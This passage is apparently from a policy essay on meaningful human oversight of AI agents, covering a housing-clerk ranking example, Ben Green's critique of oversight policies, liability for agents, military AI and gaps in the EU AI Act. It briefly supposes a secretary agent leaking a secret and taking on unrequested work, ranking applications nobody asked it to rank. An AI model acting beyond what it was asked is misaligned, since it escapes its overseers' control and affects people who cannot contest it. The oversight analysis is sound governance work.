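Crick argues that without authority, control and a way to contest the result, a human in the loop can hide the fact that an organisation has handed the decision to a machine. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) gives an imaginary case that shows how one of these can be present without the others. A housing clerk receives a ranked list of 200 applicants each morning, with a one-line reason beside each name. She may move anyone up or down, but she has only forty minutes, or twelve seconds per applicant. She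 can't see what the ranking left out, and the applicants have no way to speak to her. She has authority but little control, and the applicants can't contest the result.

Contestability also requires that people affected by an agent's decisions can challenge them, which tracking and tracing do not. The secretary agent could respond perfectly to the leader's reasons, and she could accept full responsibility for it, while a student it turned away had no idea that a machine had written the refusal. Adding a line to the agent's messages explaining how to reach her would take little effort.

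DG Humana was commenting on a joint statement that two groups of European Commission advisers, one on science and one on ethics, published on 16 November 2026. The advisers call for "meaningful human oversight" and recommend strong rules, a pace of development that matches the danger, independent capacity to evaluate models, and a system for safety and continuous learning. They also want stronger safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. The last two criteria suit agents well because they depend on how the system acts as well as its field of use.

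### Ben Green's objection

The American researcher Ben Green doubts the assumption behind all these proposals that better rules can make human oversight work. In a 2022 paper that Crick summarises, Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that they often rely on people to do things that, according to the evidence, people can't do reliably. Such a policy can do harm by reassuring the public about a flawed system and making that system easier to adopt. It also lets an agency and its supplier blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

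Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands gives this argument considerable support. A law that named the experiment's testers as the safeguard would have offered little protection.

Green would shift the burden to institutions. Under his proposal, as described in the Effective Altruism Forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an agency would have to justify and evaluate a system, then submit it to democratic review and approval. That makes sense for software that decides who receives benefits. It would be excessive for one person's email agent, although a company that sells a million such agents could reasonably be required to show that its approval prompts work.

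One reply is that reviewers have other jobs besides catching errors. Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, whose work Crick also summarises, point out that a person may be there to justify a decision, answer for it, slow the process down or deal with the people affected. A clerk who rarely spots a bad ranking may still be the only person an applicant can talk to. But this defence works only if the organisation is honest about the job, and doesn't, for example, employ someone to talk to applicants and then tell a court that she checks the ranking.

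Johann Laux argues instead that oversight depends on the institution around the reviewer, including its incentives and training. Article 26 partly reflects this view by requiring that reviewers have authority and support. Green's evidence is still a good reason for regulators to ask for proof that oversight works. An organisation could mix known errors into the reviewer's ordinary work and measure how many she catches, much as Anthropic did. If she catches one in seven, the organisation should not count her as the main safeguard.

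### Who is liable for an agent's acts

Developers can also pass blame to the organisations that use their systems. The UK committee found that large developers have too much freedom to do this, and that these organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent harm. It wants responsibility to rest with whoever can best prevent the harm. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026), Rossini likewise finds that important gaps remain in liability for agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

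If the secretary agent leaks a secret because of a fault its maker knew about, the maker should bear most of the liability under the committee's principle, whatever its terms of use say. The maker could have fixed the fault for every customer, while the leader could only watch for it. If the leader had told the agent to send the secret, she should be liable under the same principle.

### Weapons

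The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so Article 14 does not apply to the weapons that gave rise to the phrase "meaningful human control". Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe the legal and ethical framework for military AI as contested and incomplete. They want states and armed forces to agree on definitions first, and recommend meaningful human control, limits built into the design, and oversight throughout a system's life. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues for meaningful human control within the US Department of Defense.

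Zampaglione and colleagues are concerned about battlefield management systems as well as weapons that fire by themselves. Armed forces can use agents in these systems, which help commanders follow a battle and direct their forces. They warn that unexpected behaviour in such a system could produce unreliable intelligence or inaccurate targeting. The officer who approves a strike would then be choosing from options that the agent had distorted.

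The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had the final decision, but too little time and information to make it well. To be useful, a rule that a person must make the final decision would therefore also specify what the person must know and how long she must have. The advocacy group Article 36 asked for much of this in 2013.

### What the rules leave to the operator

Lawmakers have set few limits on task allocation. The rule on remote identification and the Virginia law each reserve a decision for people, and the UK committee would ban some uses. Otherwise, Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what the overseer must be able to do, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. A university could give an agent almost all its recruitment work, provided that someone competent could understand, correct and stop the agent.

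The rules are less suited to agents that take initiative. The UK committee defines agents as software that pursues "pre-specified objectives", which doesn't obviously describe an agent that looks for work nobody has requested. The secretary agent might notice the applications in the leader's inbox and rank them before she asks. The Act's high-risk category depends largely on a system's intended purpose, and neither she nor the provider intended the agent to rank applications. The provider could avoid the problem by blocking such tasks until an operator switches them on, and the leader could also rule them out in her agenda.

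These rules mostly do not cover shared goals. Oversight under Article 14 aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. An agent could respect all of these and still fill the leader's week with meetings with journalists, so her students would have to rely on her own priorities or her university's supervision rules for time with her. Similarly, the four research groups that share a computing budget could each have an agent with a trained overseer and a working stop button, but Article 14 would not require anyone to decide whose jobs should run first.
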